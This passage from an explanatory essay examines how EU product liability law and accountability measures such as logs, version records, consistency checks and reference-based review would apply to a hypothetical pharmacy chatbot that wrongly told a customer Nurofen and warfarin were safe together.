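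Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, while Riehl did not believe ChatGPT and Walters could not prove a loss. These differences, and the different legal rules for defamation and misrepresentation, explain the results better than anything about the technology.

### The pharmacy case under European law

European product liability law does not require the injured person to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces rules from 1985 and covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, so it would cover a pharmacy assistant launched in 2027. (The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the cutoff as 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed it.) Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adapt their national laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

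Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), which the Parliament and the Council approved. Its introduction makes clear that this includes software in the cloud and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so they cover the customer's bleeding but not a purely financial loss such as Moffatt's overpaid fare.

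The pharmacy counts as a manufacturer because it offers the assistant under its own name. The developer may also be liable if its model is a defective component. If the pharmacy had used a free open-source model that its creators supplied outside any commercial activity, the pharmacy would be liable but the creators would not.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product, and customers can be expected to call a medicine by its brand name. A warning can affect what safety people are entitled to expect, but a company can't use its terms of service to limit its liability to the injured person. Software companies used this kind of contract, Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, to keep the profits of ownership while refusing the liability.

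The pharmacy's best argument may be that the customer relied on information. The European Union's definition of a product excludes information, such as media files and e-books. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper with a harmful health tip was not a defective product. The customer could reply that the assistant is software and caused the harm by running, whereas a newspaper only carries text that somebody wrote. The directive does not settle which view applies to a chatbot's answers.

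If the customer wins this argument, proof becomes easier. The customer must normally prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court can order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. The directive then provides several presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it has to disclose, if the product breaks a relevant safety rule, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.
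- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that what remains to be proved is likely.

The relevant causal link is between the defective product and the bleeding, so the customer does not have to explain why "Nurofen" led to different logits from "ibuprofen", or calculate the probability that the wording caused the error. A screenshot, a medical report and repeated tests with the same result could be enough evidence.

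Failure rates can also serve as evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case about pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate. The Court of Justice held that a court could treat them as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. The customer could similarly present test results for many brand names. However, pacemaker patients' lives depend on their devices, and people may expect less from a chatbot.

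The pharmacy and the developer can defend themselves in several ways. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This would be hard to argue here, because a simple test with brand names would have revealed the defect. The developer could argue that the defect came from the pharmacy's design, particularly its 40-word limit. The pharmacy could blame the customer for using a brand name, but using a common one is hardly a fault.

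If both companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either, without waiting for them to settle how to divide it. With damages of €30,000, the pharmacy might pay everything and then seek a share from the developer. This again raises the difficulty of dividing an interaction between causes, since Shapley shares and other methods would give different splits. But both companies have access to logs and test results, and they could have agreed on a division in their contract.

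The disclosure rule applies only to evidence the defendant has. If the pharmacy never stored its conversations, it has no logs to disclose. The customer could still rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases, but would have less evidence to show that a defect was likely.

The EU's AI Act partly addresses this gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them to record events automatically, and deployers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Chaturvedi and colleagues say the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Even if the pharmacy's assistant counted as a medical device,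 the duty to keep logs would not yet apply in 2027.

### Logs, version records and layers of responsibility

The pharmacy could reproduce the error because its assistant had not changed. If the pharmacy had removed the length limit for unrelated reasons a day after the customer's question, the same question would have produced a correct warning, and the customer's screenshot would have been the only evidence of the error.

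Complete logs would solve this problem but expose private information. A pharmacy's logs, for example, would reveal people's illnesses and medicines. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected that the conversations contained private and confidential information about users who had no part in the case and no chance to object. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs, and advises companies that courts can demand such records as evidence.

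Version records are less intrusive because they would contain no customer data. The pharmacy could store each version of its instructions and settings once, together with the exact version of the model, and attach the record's number to every answer. With the number and the screenshot, an investigator could run the customer's question under the old instructions and then remove the length limit to see whether the answer changed. This works only if the developer keeps the old model available and the screenshot shows the whole conversation. If the assistant uses a search tool, the pharmacy also has to record which documents the tool fetched.

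Chaturvedi and colleagues divide accountability into four layers: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. Provenance covers where the model and its data come from. In the pharmacy case, the developer could have supplied separate results for brand names and ingredients, and the pharmacy would then have noticed a difference before launch.

Application logic includes automatic checks on answers. One kind of check runs the same prompt several times and measures how much the answers disagree. If ten responses fall into groups of seven, two and one with different meanings, their entropy is

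−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

compared with a maximum of about 1.10 for three groups. This would signal a problem. But the pharmacy's assistant gives the same wrong answer every time at temperature zero, so its entropy is zero and the check would find nothing. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't catch confident, consistent errors.

Another kind of check compares the answer with a trusted reference, such as a table of drug interactions, and scores it by the share of its claims that the reference supports. In their example, the reference supports three of an answer's four claims, so the answer scores 0.75. This is below the threshold of 0.85, so the system would send it to a person for review. The pharmacy's answer made only one claim, which was false, so it would score 0 and the system would stop it. However, a longer answer with nine correct claims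 and the same false one would score 0.90 and pass. A pharmacy's system should stop any answer that contains an unsupported claim that two medicines are safe together, whatever its score.

Whoever chooses the threshold decides how many errors to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a decision that someone has to justify and record. A similar record for the 40-word limit could include its justification, the name of the person who approved it, and the tests they ran. Thompson's questions would then be easier to apply to individual people.

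Human oversight would work better if the pharmacist reviewed only the flagged answers. If the reference check flagged 2% of the 600 answers in a shift, the pharmacist would have 12 to review, with 40 minutes for each instead of 48 seconds. The pharmacist would also need to see the reference table and have the power to change the answer before the customer received it.

These measures are not yet well tested. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe their framework as an unvalidated summary of existing work, and found that researchers have argued for most such mechanisms without measuring their effects. Still, some benefits are easy to see in the pharmacy case. Governance and redress would include a named person the customer could complain to and a procedure for correcting the error. If the pharmacy also kept its customers' questions for a few months, it could find and warn everyone who had asked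 about Nurofen and warfarin since the length limit came in, even before anyone had worked out why the brand name mattered.
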